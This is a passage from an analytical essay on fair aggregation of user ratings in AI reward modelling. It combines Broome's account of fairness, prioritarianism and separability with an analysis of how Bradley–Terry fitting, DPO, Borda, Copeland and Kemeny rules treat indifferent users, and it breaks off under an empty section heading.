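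This motive fits the case of Anna and Ben better than that of Robinson, who is alone on his island. An even chance of 9 or 0 is better for him than a certain 4, and no one else exists. Rabinowicz's prioritarian still ranks the safe option higher, because the square root of 4 is 2, while the roots of 9 and 0 average 1.5. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue in *Equality versus Priority* that egalitarian views do more to respect both the unity of the individual and the separateness of persons. An egalitarian finds no inequality in Robinson's case, so she can let him balance his own chances as he likes. Rabinowicz accepts that morality and prudence diverge here, and Broome agrees that this follows from Rabinowicz's interpretation. The result is still strange from the standpoint of self-interested common sense, since the gamble is morally worse than the safe option even though it is better for the only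 person it could affect.

Rabinowicz's version also has to distinguish sharply between outcomes and prospects, because it applies the Pareto principle to outcomes but not to prospects. He therefore takes outcomes to be complete possible worlds, in which every question of fact is settled. Users never rate complete worlds, because their ratings of a response already allow for what might happen if they follow it.

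A designer who wants to give priority to the worse off then has to choose whether to apply the transform to people's prospects or to their outcomes. If Anna and Ben both rate the gamble 10.5 and the designer takes square roots of those ratings, the gamble scores 6.48 and beats the safe option's 6.32. If she could take the roots of their eventual outcomes instead, the gamble would score 6.24 and lose. Broome credits the philosopher David McCarthy with a worked-out theory of ex-ante prioritarianism, which starts from each person's prospects and gives up the assumption that overall value follows expected utility theory. A designer who relies on ratings collected before anyone knows how an answer turned out is pushed towards McCarthy's theory, whether or not she finds it more convincing than Rabinowicz's.

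## Counting unfairness inside each user's rating

Someone who cares about equality may still be able to combine users' ratings by adding them up. Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, counts unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. If Ben gets less than Anna for no good reason, the rating of how well off he is should reflect both what he gets and the unfairness he suffers. A plain sum then responds to inequality, because the inequality has already lowered some of the ratings.

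### G and H again

A user's service rating covers only the answers she gets, and her full rating also includes any harm from unfairness. Each user's coin-flip chances were the same under policies G and H, but G always gave Anna and Ben equal service and H never did. Suppose getting worse service than the other for no reason is a harm of size h.

| Policy | Heads: Anna, Ben | Tails: Anna, Ben | Average total |
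|---|---|---|---|
| G | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| H | 2, 1 − h | 1 − h, 2 | 3 − h |

G has a higher total rating than H whenever h is above zero. It is also better for each person, since Anna and Ben both average 1.5 under G and 1.5 − h/2 under H. The Pareto principle for prospects therefore now ranks G above H, whereas it ranked them equally when the ratings covered only service.

Counting unfairness inside each person's rating also removes an awkward result of penalizing gaps. When each 2 in H rose to 2.2, G still scored higher under the gap penalty, although H gave both people a higher average. With h at 0.3, the full ratings under the improved H are 2.2 and 0.7, so each person averages 1.45 and G is better for both. If the 2s rose to 2.4, each person would average 1.55, and H would be better for both and better overall.

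Broome criticises a 2009 paper by Otsuka and Voorhoeve for apparently affirming all the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem while denying its conclusion. An egalitarian who counts the harm of unfairness inside each person's rating avoids this inconsistency, because she can accept both the assumptions and the conclusion. She can also explain why sharing between people seems different from risk to one person, since only sharing can cause this harm.

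The same method works for the example with eleven people. For each pair of people, it subtracts 1/22 of a point from the lower of their two ratings for every point of gap between them.

| Distribution | Anna | Ben | Each of the other nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| D | 4 | 0.45 | 1.91 | 21.64 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 0.91 | 12.18 |
| F | 4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 12.64 |

The totals are the same as under the gap penalty, so C still beats D and F still beats E. But they are now plain sums of the users' ratings, and the nine others are no longer indifferent. Each rates D 0.09 lower than C and F about 0.05 lower than E. Strong separability requires the same verdict in two comparisons only if the users outside the group are indifferent in both, so it no longer forces the egalitarian to give the same verdict here.

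On this account, levelling down can benefit someone, contrary to Parfit's objection. Lowering Anna from 4 to 1 in F raises the other ten from 0.86 to 1 each, because nobody is above them any more, though the total still falls. A critic can fairly answer that the ten have gained nothing they could use. Whether they are better off depends on whether unfairness is itself a harm, which the arithmetic can't settle.

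### Which inequalities are unfair

Penalizing every gap between users assumes that they should all fare equally well. On Broome's theory, as Piller explains it in *Treating Broome Fairly*, fairness concerns only claims, which are reasons for giving someone a good that amount to duties owed to that person. Claims can come from needs, rights or debts of gratitude, among other things. Someone who needs an onion for her dinner has no claim on most people's onions, but she may have a claim on those of a neighbour she has helped.

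Fairness requires that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength." If Anna and Ben pay the same subscription for the same service, their claims are plausibly equal, and H is unfair to whoever gets 1. If Anna's claim is twice as strong as Ben's, equal service may be unfair to her. A user who scores every answer 2 because she dislikes talking to computers may have no complaint, even if she is far below the others.

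Claims also ought to be satisfied, but Broome treats this as a requirement separate from fairness. Fairness depends only on how people fare relative to one another, so giving nobody anything can be perfectly fair. Piller's example is a doctor who can treat either one patient or two others, all with equal claims. Treating none of them is the only perfectly fair option, but the doctor should obviously treat someone, because the benefit outweighs the unfairness. In the sum of full ratings, h is weighed against benefits in the same way.

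In Broome's account, the number of people on each side doesn't affect what is fair. Suppose 100 users have equal claims, and 60 want one style of answer while 40 want another. Always using the majority's style satisfies 60 users on each prompt and never satisfies the other 40. Using each style half the time satisfies only 50 on average, but every user gets what she wants equally often. A designer who follows Broome has to decide whether that equality is worth satisfying ten fewer users per prompt on average.

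When only one person can have a good, Broome favours a lottery if the claims are equal or nearly so. Piller stresses that a lottery is second best. It gives people equal chances but unequal outcomes, so it is fairer than giving the good to one of them outright and less fair than withholding it from everyone. The size of h should therefore depend on the procedure. A third policy, K, always gives Anna 2 and Ben 1. Counting service ratings alone, H and K both total 3. If Ben's harm is 0.5 under K, where he never had a chance, and the loser's harm is 0.3 under H, then H totals 2.7 and K totals 2.5. Counting the harm inside the ratings thus accommodates Diamond's objection to Harsanyi that a fair lottery is better than giving the good to one person outright.

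Proportion is a limited guide to fairness. Brad Hooker imagines that you need a medicine to save your life and I need it to save my little finger. He finds it highly implausible that fairness would require giving me a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting it. Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't imply a lottery here, because the unfairness would be much greater if the weaker claim won. That seems right, but then a designer can't calculate h from a formula. Broome says that he doesn't mean "proportion" too precisely.

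### Who is still indifferent

In the original example, users A, B and C rate answer x at (8, 4, 2) and answer y at (5, 6, 2). Because C rates both the same, it seems a designer could leave C out. We assume that x and y are policies, that the three users have equal claims, and that each user's rating drops by 0.3 for every point by which another user's rating exceeds it.

| User | Full rating of x | Full rating of y |
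|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4.7 |
| B | 2.8 | 6 |
| C | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Total | 10.4 | 10.6 |

C gets the same service either way but is further behind the others under x, so C is a concerned user. A and B alone would favour x by 10.8 to 10.7, but C's stake of 0.3 makes y the winner. A designer who dropped C after looking only at service ratings would wrongly pick x.

If C's service rating rises to 9 under both options, nobody is above C, so C suffers no unfairness and is indifferent even when unfairness is counted. But A and B are now below C, by different amounts under x and y. Their full ratings become 7.7 and 1.3 under x, and 3.5 and 5.1 under y. With C's 9 added to each total, x wins by 18 to 17.6.

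This doesn't violate strong separability, which requires the ranking to stay the same only when A's and B's ratings stay the same. But it removes much of the practical appeal Fleming saw in the condition, because the designer has to know how well the system serves C before she can work out how good x and y are for A and B.

### Can any rule be rescued this way?

If a designer may adjust ratings whenever a rule conflicts with separability, the condition excludes nothing. Under the median rule, for example, the rating level of the indifferent user, C, decided between the other two users. Suppose each user's full rating of an option is one third of the median service rating. The three full ratings then add up to the median, so the median rule is a sum, and C's apparent influence is just C's interest in a high median. The same adjustment works for any rule that gives each option a score, including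 one that uses only A's ratings.

Broome raised this worry himself, in the case of transitivity. Mamou's (2018) *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* retells Broome's example of Maurice, who would choose staying at home over going to Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. Maurice defends this cycle by saying that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different outcome, because it makes him look like a coward. There are now four outcomes and no cycle. But anyone could defend any cycle by splitting outcomes this way, and then transitivity would rule nothing out.

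Broome suggests two ways to stop this. The first is a principle of individuation, under which two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second allows finer distinctions but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes unless something about them makes a preference rational. If the fear of looking cowardly gives Maurice no good reason to distinguish his two ways of staying at home, they are the same outcome under the first principle, and different outcomes that he has to value equally under the second.

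Either limit also applies to separability. Two situations in which C gets the same service can differ in value for C only if there is a good reason to regard one as worse for C. Unfair treatment is such a reason if Broome is right about fairness, but a fall in the median rating is not, so this attempt to rescue the median rule fails.

Counting unfairness inside each user's rating means that separability no longer works as a purely formal test. People have to agree on which differences are good or bad for a person before they can say whether a rule violates it. Two designers with the same data could disagree about whether a rule does so simply because one thinks unfairness harms people and the other doesn't.

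Broome aimed his argument at the view, which goes back to David Hume, that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent. He held that supporters of this view can't use either limit, since both rule out some preferences as unreasonable. Mamou disagrees. He thinks decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already includes everything relevant to the person choosing, and doesn't address whether that description is legitimate. Even if this rescues the Humean view, a developer who takes users' preferences as she finds them still can't tell a real grievance from an invented one.

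The philosopher James Dreier proposed asking the person. If Maurice would rank staying at home, when he could have gone to Rome, above mountaineering, that preference supports his distinction, even though he could never face such a choice. Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because she feels homesick in Rome only when she could have stayed at home. The context changes how much she values Rome, not how much she values home, so she can fail Dreier's test although her choices make sense. Mamou still allows that such hypothetical preferences may be evidence. Similarly, a designer could ask C whether the same answers would be worse for her if other people got better ones, as long as the designer doesn't treat C's reply as proof.

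### Levels that cannot be combined

The theorem that derives adding up ratings from separability assumes that every combination of users' ratings is possible. Under H, Ben's outcome may be getting 1 while Anna gets 2. No distribution could give both of them this kind of outcome, because each would have to get less than the other. Similarly, nobody can suffer the harm of being treated worse than someone else under an equal distribution.

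The problem is smaller when stated in numbers, but it doesn't vanish. C's full rating of x was −0.4. If service ratings can't fall below 0, the three users can't all have a full rating of −0.4, because equal service causes no harm from unfairness, and under unequal service the best-served user has nobody above her. If answers could be bad enough to get a service rating of −0.4, all three users could have that full rating without any unfairness.

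The proof by measuring rod also becomes harder to carry out, because it gives one user a small gain while holding another's rating fixed. Suppose there are only two users, A at 5 and C at 2, with the same penalty of 0.3 for each point by which C trails A. C's full rating is 1.1. Raising A to 6 would lower it to 0.8, so to keep it at 1.1 the designer must also improve C's service to about 2.23. Such compensation is often possible, but the resulting comparisons are much less natural than ones that raise A and leave C's service unchanged.

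Chateauneuf and Wakker's extension of Debreu's theorem covers some sets of options with missing combinations, so the additive form may still hold. Someone who counts unfairness inside the ratings would have to show that it does, or assume it directly.

### What a user can't see

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot in Welsh and rates its answers 4 out of 10, while people who write in English rate theirs 8. If both groups have an equal claim to good answers, this is unfair to her. But she can't see the unfairness when she gives feedback, because her screen shows only the answer to her own prompt, which she rates with a thumb, or two possible answers, from which she picks the better one.

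Piller compares fairness to equality of wealth, which we can't judge by counting only one person's money. Similarly, we can't tell whether someone was treated fairly by looking only at how that person was treated. Ratings of single answers are therefore service ratings at best. Adding them up leaves G and H tied, even if every user would strongly object to unfair treatment once they learned of it.

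If an unfairness nobody notices does no harm, the ratings are missing nothing. Broome can reject that premise, because *Weighing goods* is about what is good for people, which may or may not depend on their preferences. He expects economists to find it worryingly paternalistic to separate people's good from their preferences, but denies that merely speaking of a person's good is paternalistic. That may be right, but a developer who lowers a contented user's rating because she thinks he is treated unfairly is doing more than speaking of his good, since the lower number can change which behaviour the system learns.

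### What a designer could do

The designer could tell each user how well a policy serves people like her and how well it serves others, then ask her to rate how good the whole policy is for her, including any unfairness. Adding these ratings satisfies strong separability. A user can be ignored when comparing two policies only if neither her own service nor how it compares with others' makes one policy better for her. But a change in C's service could alter A's and B's ratings, so the designer would have to ask A and B again.

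The wording of the rating question would be important. If Anna marks H down because it is unfair to Ben, and Ben marks it down too, the sum counts his harm twice. On Broome's account, the harm is Ben's alone, so Anna's rating must leave out her disapproval on his behalf. People may find it hard to separate harm to themselves from disapproval on behalf of others, and few can say precisely how much a gap in service harms them.

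A designer could also collect service ratings as usual and put a fairness term outside them. In *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue that a concern with unequal outcomes alone can't explain why trade-offs between people should carry different weight from trade-offs within one life. They argue that a view that also counts the unfairness of unequal expected utilities can explain this. A designer could copy that view by subtracting 0.3 per point of gap in results and 0.2 per point of gap in average ratings. G, H and K would then score 3, 2.7 and 2.5, the same scores as when the harms were inside the ratings.

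Such a rule isn't strongly separable when applied to service ratings, because C's level affects the gaps between users. C therefore matters even when both options serve C equally well. The rule also needs levels that are comparable between users and a penalty that shrinks as the number of users grows. With 1,000 users and a penalty of more than 1/999 per point of gap between two people, a gain for the best-served user would lower the total. The gaps depend on the whole policy, so a single answer can't be scored for fairness on its own.

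Finally, the designer could accept the loss and add up service ratings, or a concave transform of them if she wants to give priority to badly served users. This rule is strongly separable, so the designer can leave out anyone whose service is the same under both options without finding out how well that person fares. But G and H tie, and unfairness like that to the Welsh speaker counts only through the low rating she gives her own answers. That may be tolerable when choosing between two styles of film recommendation, where hardly anyone has a claim to one style over the other. It is harder to defend when people have equal claims to something they need, such as usable medical advice in their own language.

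## What fitting a reward to pairwise comparisons does with indifferent users

Most reward models are trained on pairwise comparisons, which provide even less information than service ratings. Fitting one reward to everyone's choices is in effect a rule for aggregating preferences, although nobody chose it as one. Whether this rule ignores an indifferent user depends on factors that have little to do with her, such as how often evaluators saw each pair of answers.

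### How the fit orders answers

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user picks x over y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function. Each recorded choice of x over y adds

log(1 + e^(r(y) − r(x)))

to the loss. This term is small when x's reward is far above y's and large when it is far below. Fitting means finding the rewards with the lowest total loss.

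At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero, so the number of wins predicted from the rewards for each answer equals the number it had in the data.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses this condition to show that when users disagree, the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. This result assumes that the model can give every answer any reward and that evaluators compare every pair equally often.

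To see why, suppose x won more comparisons than y but the fit gave x a reward no higher than y's. Then the model would predict that x wins no more often than y against any third answer, and at most half the time against y. The total predicted wins for x could not exceed those for y, which contradicts the condition. The argument still works if the developer adds a small penalty on large rewards to guarantee that a best fit exists.

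Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward, also follows the Borda count, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025). *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) still describes standard reward fitting as "Borda-like aggregation".

### Half a win for each side

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat a user who is indifferent between two answers as choosing each of them half the time. Suppose user C rates x and y equally. When she compares them, each gets half a win. When she compares them with a third answer z, she prefers both to z, prefers z to both, or rates all three equally, so she again adds the same amount to x and y. Removing her therefore doesn't change whether x ranks above y.

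This rule is additive in a sense. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a user's contribution to an answer's Borda count is the share of the pool that she rates below it, with ties counting half. That share is a transform of her rating, and the rule averages the transformed ratings. But the transform depends on what else is in the pool. If A slightly prefers x to y, that preference counts for far more when fifty other answers fall between them in A's ranking than when none do. So the ranking of x and y can depend on users' ratings of other answers, whereas in the usual setting for strong separability it depends only on their ratings of x and y. C, who is indifferent between x and y, still has no effect on how they rank.

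An indifferent user doesn't change the order of the rewards, but she does shrink the gaps between them. Suppose there are only two answers, x and y, and users A and C compare them equally often. A picks x three times out of four, and C is indifferent. Fitting A's choices alone gives x a reward log 3, or about 1.10, higher than y's. With C's choices included, x wins 62.5% of the time and the gap falls to 0.51. Training with the usual penalty for changing the model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 1 and the model first gave x and y equal chances, it would end up choosing x 75% of the time without C and 62.5% with her.

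How high C rates the two tied answers can also affect the fitted gap between them. Suppose two users rank the answers x, y, z from best to worst, one ranks them y, x, z, and one ranks them z, x, y. C ties x and y. If C puts both above z, the fitted gap between x and y is 0.62, and if C puts both below z, it is 0.55. The difference is small, but a developer who mixes several reward signals uses the gaps as well as the order.

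### When some pairs come up more often than others

In real data, most pairs of possible answers are never compared, so the assumption that every pair is compared equally often is convenient for a proof but unrealistic. The model also changes while developers collect the data, so later answers are compared with different alternatives than earlier ones.

Suppose two users rank the answers z, y, x from best to worst, and one ranks them x, y, z. If each of the three compares every pair, the fitted reward ranks y above x. Now add ten users who are indifferent between x and y. The next table gives the fitted rewards, with y's reward set to 0.

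| Comparisons | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first three users, all pairs | −0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Plus ten users who see only x against z, and choose x | 0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Plus ten users who see only x against z, and choose z | −1.12 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Plus ten users who prefer both x and y to z, all pairs | −0.12 | 0 | −1.77 |

In the second row, x passes y. The ten newcomers like x and y equally, but nobody asked them about y, so their preference for x over z raises x's reward relative to y's. In the third row they dislike x and y equally, and their comparisons lower x's reward relative to y's. The ranking of x and y therefore depends on how much ten people like the two answers, even though those people are indifferent between them, which violates strong separability.

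The last row shows that the sampling causes the problem. When the ten users compare every pair and split evenly between x and y, y stays ahead, but by much less than before.

If the developer cares only about x and y, she needs each other answer to be compared with x as often as with y, rather than every pair to be sampled equally. The argument about predicted wins then works for x and y. She could sometimes achieve this by reweighting the data she has, but reweighting can't make up for comparisons that nobody made.

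According to Ge and colleagues, Noothigattu and co-authors showed in 2020 that the fit can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences, using examples in which some pairs were compared more often than others. Ge and colleagues proved that for linear rewards this can happen even when all pairs are compared equally often. Equal sampling prevents users who are indifferent between x and y from changing the order of the two, but it doesn't guarantee that the fit follows the majority.

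### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

A developer who wants the fit to follow the majority can give each pair a single label, naming the answer most users chose. According to *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), fitting a reward to such labels amounts to using Copeland's rule, which scores an answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote. The condition on wins also explains this, because each pair now counts as one win for the majority's favourite, so an answer's wins are the number of answers it beats.

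An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows the attraction.

| Share of users | Rating of x | Rating of y | Rating of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Most users prefer x to each of the others, and x also has the highest average rating, 6 compared with 2.8 and 2. But y wins 65% of its comparisons and x wins only 60%, because y beats z so often. Ordinary fitting therefore ranks y first, while fitting to majority labels ranks x first.

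The drawback is that indifferent users regain their influence. Suppose three users rank the answers x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by two votes to one, so all three answers tie under Copeland's rule. Now add two users who rate x and y equally and above z. The vote between x and y is still two to one, but x now beats z by three to two. That gives x two victories and y one, so two users who are indifferent between x and y have put x ahead of y.

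Copeland's rule counts a victory by one vote the same as a victory by a thousand. The newcomers' votes for x over z turned x's defeat into a victory, while their votes for y over z only widened y's existing lead. The Borda count would have given both sets of votes the same weight, and x and y would have stayed tied with six wins each out of ten.

Xiao and colleagues assume that users never tie two answers, and say in a footnote that ties "can be resolved arbitrarily." But in this example, how ties are resolved matters. If the two newcomers had to choose between x and y and both happened to click y, then y would beat x by three votes to two and come first.

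They also argue that much real data already has the right form, because usually at most one person labels each comparison. Every pair then has a single winner, as it would with a majority label, and they offer this as one reason why RLHF works well in practice. But one person's label can differ from the majority's. If 60% of users prefer x to y, a single label will favour y 40% of the time. With a large pool of answers, these sampling errors average out, and the number of wins x collects is close to the sum of its chances of beating each of the others. That sum is its Borda count multiplied by the number of comparisons. Fitting a reward to data with one randomly chosen labeller per pair should therefore roughly recover the population's Borda order, and treat indifferent users as the Borda count does.

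The options for a third rule are limited. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points by position in each user's ranking, the Borda count is the only one a developer can compute from the share of users who prefer each answer in each pair. Counting first places, for instance, requires whole rankings. Copeland's rule can also be computed from those shares, but it doesn't award points by position.

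### Merging two groups of voters

Ranking separability requires that when two groups with the same ranking merge, the combined group keeps that ranking. The Borda count meets this requirement if evaluators in both groups compare all pairs equally often, because the groups' wins then add up.

Ge and colleagues report that Copeland's rule fails. Under this rule, the three voters in the cycle above produce a three-way tie. A second group has five voters, of whom two rank the answers z, y, x, two rank them y, x, z, and one ranks them x, z, y. Here y beats x by four to one, x beats z by three to two, and z beats y by three to two, so the answers tie again. Among all eight voters, y beats x by five to three and the other two comparisons are tied. This puts y alone in first place, although it only tied with the other answers in each group.

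The rule that Ge and colleagues designed also lacks ranking separability, for a similar reason. It uses linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's features, so some rankings are impossible. The rule first requires the ranking to respect every unanimous preference. Then, among the answers that some linear reward could rank first, it chooses the one with the highest Copeland score, and it fills each lower place in the same way. This gives the rule several other desirable properties, including agreement with the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can produce it.

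A linear version of Kemeny's rule satisfies ranking separability. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that disagrees least often with voters' preferences between pairs, and the linear version considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce. Disagreements add up across groups, so a ranking that is best for each of two groups is also best for both together. However, this version can violate even a unanimous preference. When Ge and colleagues add a requirement to respect unanimity, the rule no longer satisfies ranking separability.

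A developer can't tell from any of this whether a rule ignores indifferent users. Suppose two users rank the answers x, y, z, three rank them y, z, x, and two rank them z, x, y. Then four more users join, who rate x and y equally and both above z.

| Rule | Seven users | With the four indifferent between x and y |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | y above x | y above x |
| Copeland | x and y tie | x above y |
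| Kemeny | y above x | x above y |

Under Kemeny's rule, the best ranking for the seven is y, z, x, with 8 disagreements. For all eleven, it is x, y, z, with 10. Adding the four indifferent people therefore reverses the order of x and y. Kemeny's rule still satisfies ranking separability, because the four on their own tie x with y, so their ranking differs from that of the seven and the condition does not apply.

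### When answers share features

The Borda result also assumes that the model can set each answer's reward independently. A real reward model computes rewards from features of the answer, so fitting a judgement about one pair can also change the rewards of other answers.

In an extreme case, the reward has a single feature, length, and equals w times the number of paragraphs. Answer x has one paragraph, y has two and z has ten. User A always prefers the shorter answer. Two other users prefer z and are indifferent between x and y. Everyone compares every pair, and ties count half. If each answer could have its own reward, the fit would rank x above y, as user A prefers. But with one feature, the two users' votes for z make w positive, which ranks y above x. The fit then violates the full Pareto principle because of two users who have no preference between x and y.

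Adding features gives a reward model more freedom but doesn't remove every problem, since Ge and colleagues proved that linear rewards can violate even unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a one-voter example. Suppose each answer has two features and the voter's reward is half the first plus the second. She rates the answers (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1) at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so she prefers the third to the second.

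The developer fits two weights whose squares must add up to 1. The first answer is far from the others, so ranking it correctly reduces the loss a lot, and the first feature does this best. The second and third answers are close together, so ranking them correctly reduces the loss very little. Because a larger weight on one feature leaves less for the other, the fit puts nearly all the weight on the feature that best captures the large differences. The best weights are about 0.998 and 0.055, which give the third answer a reward of about −0.09, below the second answer's 0.

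Real training may have no explicit budget, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that disagreement between voters can have the same effect as one. If some voters prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, the loss has one term that grows as a's reward rises above b's and another that grows as b's rises above a's, so together they keep the two rewards close. An indifferent user whose choices split evenly would also push the rewards closer together.

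Hollender and Kraiczy prove that making the reward more flexible by using a polynomial doesn't solve this, whatever fixed degree the developer allows. Their construction has two blocs of voters, with two-thirds and one-third of the votes, who disagree about every pair of answers except one. They place the disputed answers so that only one polynomial can give them their best rewards. That polynomial slopes the wrong way between the two undisputed answers, so the one both blocs rank lower gets the higher reward. The construction takes eight answers for degree 2 and fourteen for degree 3. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, given suitable limits on the parameters.

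These are constructed worst cases, and the polynomial construction uses more answers as the degree grows. They don't show how often a large reward model overrides a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy also note that a large group of raters will rarely be unanimous. They think the problem is more pressing when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and an answer that is worse on every principle gets the higher reward.

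Ge and colleagues show that any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can also violate unanimity, so majority labels don't help here. Another remedy is to change the data rather than the rule. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under some further assumptions, the Pareto principle holds for linear rewards when the comparisons point in all directions equally often in the space of features and the differences between answers all have the same length. No ordinary dataset meets these conditions, but the result suggests that choosing which pairs to compare matters as much for unanimous users as it did for the ten who saw only x and z.

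### How much people care

An exactly indifferent user has no effect on the Borda order, but a user who slightly prefers x counts as much as one who desperately needs it, at least if both always choose the option they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A minority badly needs the information. Most comparisons therefore favour answers that omit the grant, which lowers the fitted reward for answers that mention it.

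A better fitting method can't fix this using the comparisons alone. Suppose everyone rates x at 0. In one population, half the users rate y at 3 and the other half at −1, so y is better on average. In another, half rate y at 1 and the other half at −3, so x is better on average. Both populations split evenly between x and y, so any method that uses only their choices must give the same result for both. Siththaranjan and colleagues use these two populations to prove that comparisons can't in general determine even the order of the options' average ratings.

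The Borda order matches the order of average ratings if users' departures from the average follow the same reasonably regular distribution for every answer and are independent across answers. This condition may roughly hold when users differ in small, unsystematic ways. It fails in the Pell Grant example, where one kind of answer divides users far more than the rest.

A user's consistency depends on both the strength of her preference and the noise in her choices, so a developer can't infer the strength from consistency alone. If she picks x three times out of four, the developer can infer only that her preference is 1.10 times the scale of her noise. A careful rater with a weak preference can be as consistent as a careless one with a strong preference. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale for each comparison but doesn't assume that it recovers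 annotators' noise, since disagreement may come from a vague task or from real differences between people.

Social choice theorists measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the highest average benefit available and the average benefit of the option a rule chooses from comparisons alone. If 60 users rate x at 6 and y at 5, while 40 rate x at 0 and y at 10, a majority prefers x. The average rating is 3.6 for x and 7 for y, so choosing x loses nearly half the benefit available. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006. Hollender and Kraiczy credit Gölz and colleagues (2025) with extending it to distributions of preferences, which reward learning uses to describe a population of users.

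### Who is indifferent

Comparisons are no better at showing who has nothing at stake, because most interfaces make even indifferent users pick one of the two answers. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) make the generous assumption that these users flip a fair coin. They show that anonymous choices then reveal nothing about the disagreement except the share of users who prefer x minus the share who prefer y.

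So the 100 people who split 60 to 40 at the beginning could be 60 who want x and 40 who want y, or 20 who want x and 80 who are indifferent, half of whom happened to click x. Asking each person the same question twice only partly helps to tell these cases apart.

| Population | Choose x | Give two different answers when asked twice | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 firmly want x, 40 firmly want y | 60% | 0% | 0% |
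| 20 firmly want x, 80 are tied | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 20 firmly want x, 80 have a preference that keeps changing | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| All 100 choose x with probability 60% | 60% | 48% | 0% |

Asking users the same question repeatedly separates lasting disagreement from momentary wavering. It can't distinguish indifferent users from those who change their minds at random, because an indifferent user who flips a coin produces the same clicks. Letting people decline to choose does distinguish them. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the two methods recover all three quantities only when used together: the net preference, the lasting disagreement and the share of users without a preference.

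If indifferent users don't choose as if by a fair coin flip, their votes can change which answer wins. Suppose 20 users prefer y, the other 80 are indifferent, and an indifferent user clicks whichever answer appears first 70% of the time. If x always appears first, it wins by 56 votes to 44, although nobody prefers it. Showing the answers in random order would make the indifferent votes split evenly on average, at least when the bias comes from position.

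Collecting enough data is difficult in practice. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated users. For differences as small as those in their simulation, guaranteeing that the method classifies a single pair correctly with 95% confidence takes about 570 responses that allow abstention, plus thousands of repeated and ordinary responses. Such guarantees are conservative, and the simulation used at most 64 responses with abstention per pair. But if Xiao and colleagues are right that usually at most one person labels each comparison, a developer could estimate the share of indifferent users only by pooling many similar prompts.

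Asking each user to compare three answers is another way to learn more from them. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers a population whose rewards are linear in an answer's features, with half the users having exactly the opposite weights to the other half. These users split evenly between any two answers, as would a population indifferent between all answers. With only one pairwise comparison per user, it is therefore impossible to distinguish opposed preferences from complete indifference, however many users are asked.

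Asking users to choose among three answers can distinguish indifferent users from users whose opposing preferences cancel out. Suppose the answers are short, medium and long, and half the users like length while the other half dislike it equally strongly. If the preference is worth 2 units of reward per step in length, the short and long answers each get about 44% of first choices and the medium one gets 12%. If all the users were indifferent, each answer would get a third. Chidambaram and colleagues use a result from econometrics to show that, under mild conditions and with enough variety in the answers, one choice among three per user identifies the whole distribution of preferences. A developer can then learn how many users are indifferent, but not whether any particular user is.

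Users who press a button to decline to choose aren't always indifferent. Saravanan and colleagues' category for these responses covers ties, refusals, abstentions and answers that a user finds impossible to compare. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) describe people with two strong, conflicting priorities, for whom a forced choice may distort what they want. Such a person may decline to choose just as an indifferent user does, even though she has a great deal at stake. Flanigan and Si add that what priorities such as egalitarianism imply in one case can depend on what happens in others, so a user who records a tie between two answers may still object to the policy as a whole. Developers therefore need to know what people meant by recorded ties before deciding what to do with them.

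## Whether dropping indifferent users can be made coherent

Under strong separability, an indifferent user's level can't affect a ranking, but this covers only cases where the number of users stays the same. A developer with thousands of recorded ties may want to delete them and the users who recorded them. Strong separability doesn't establish that this is safe, because deleting users reduces their number. The result also depends on whether the developer deletes whole users or only some of their comparisons.

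### When the number of users changes

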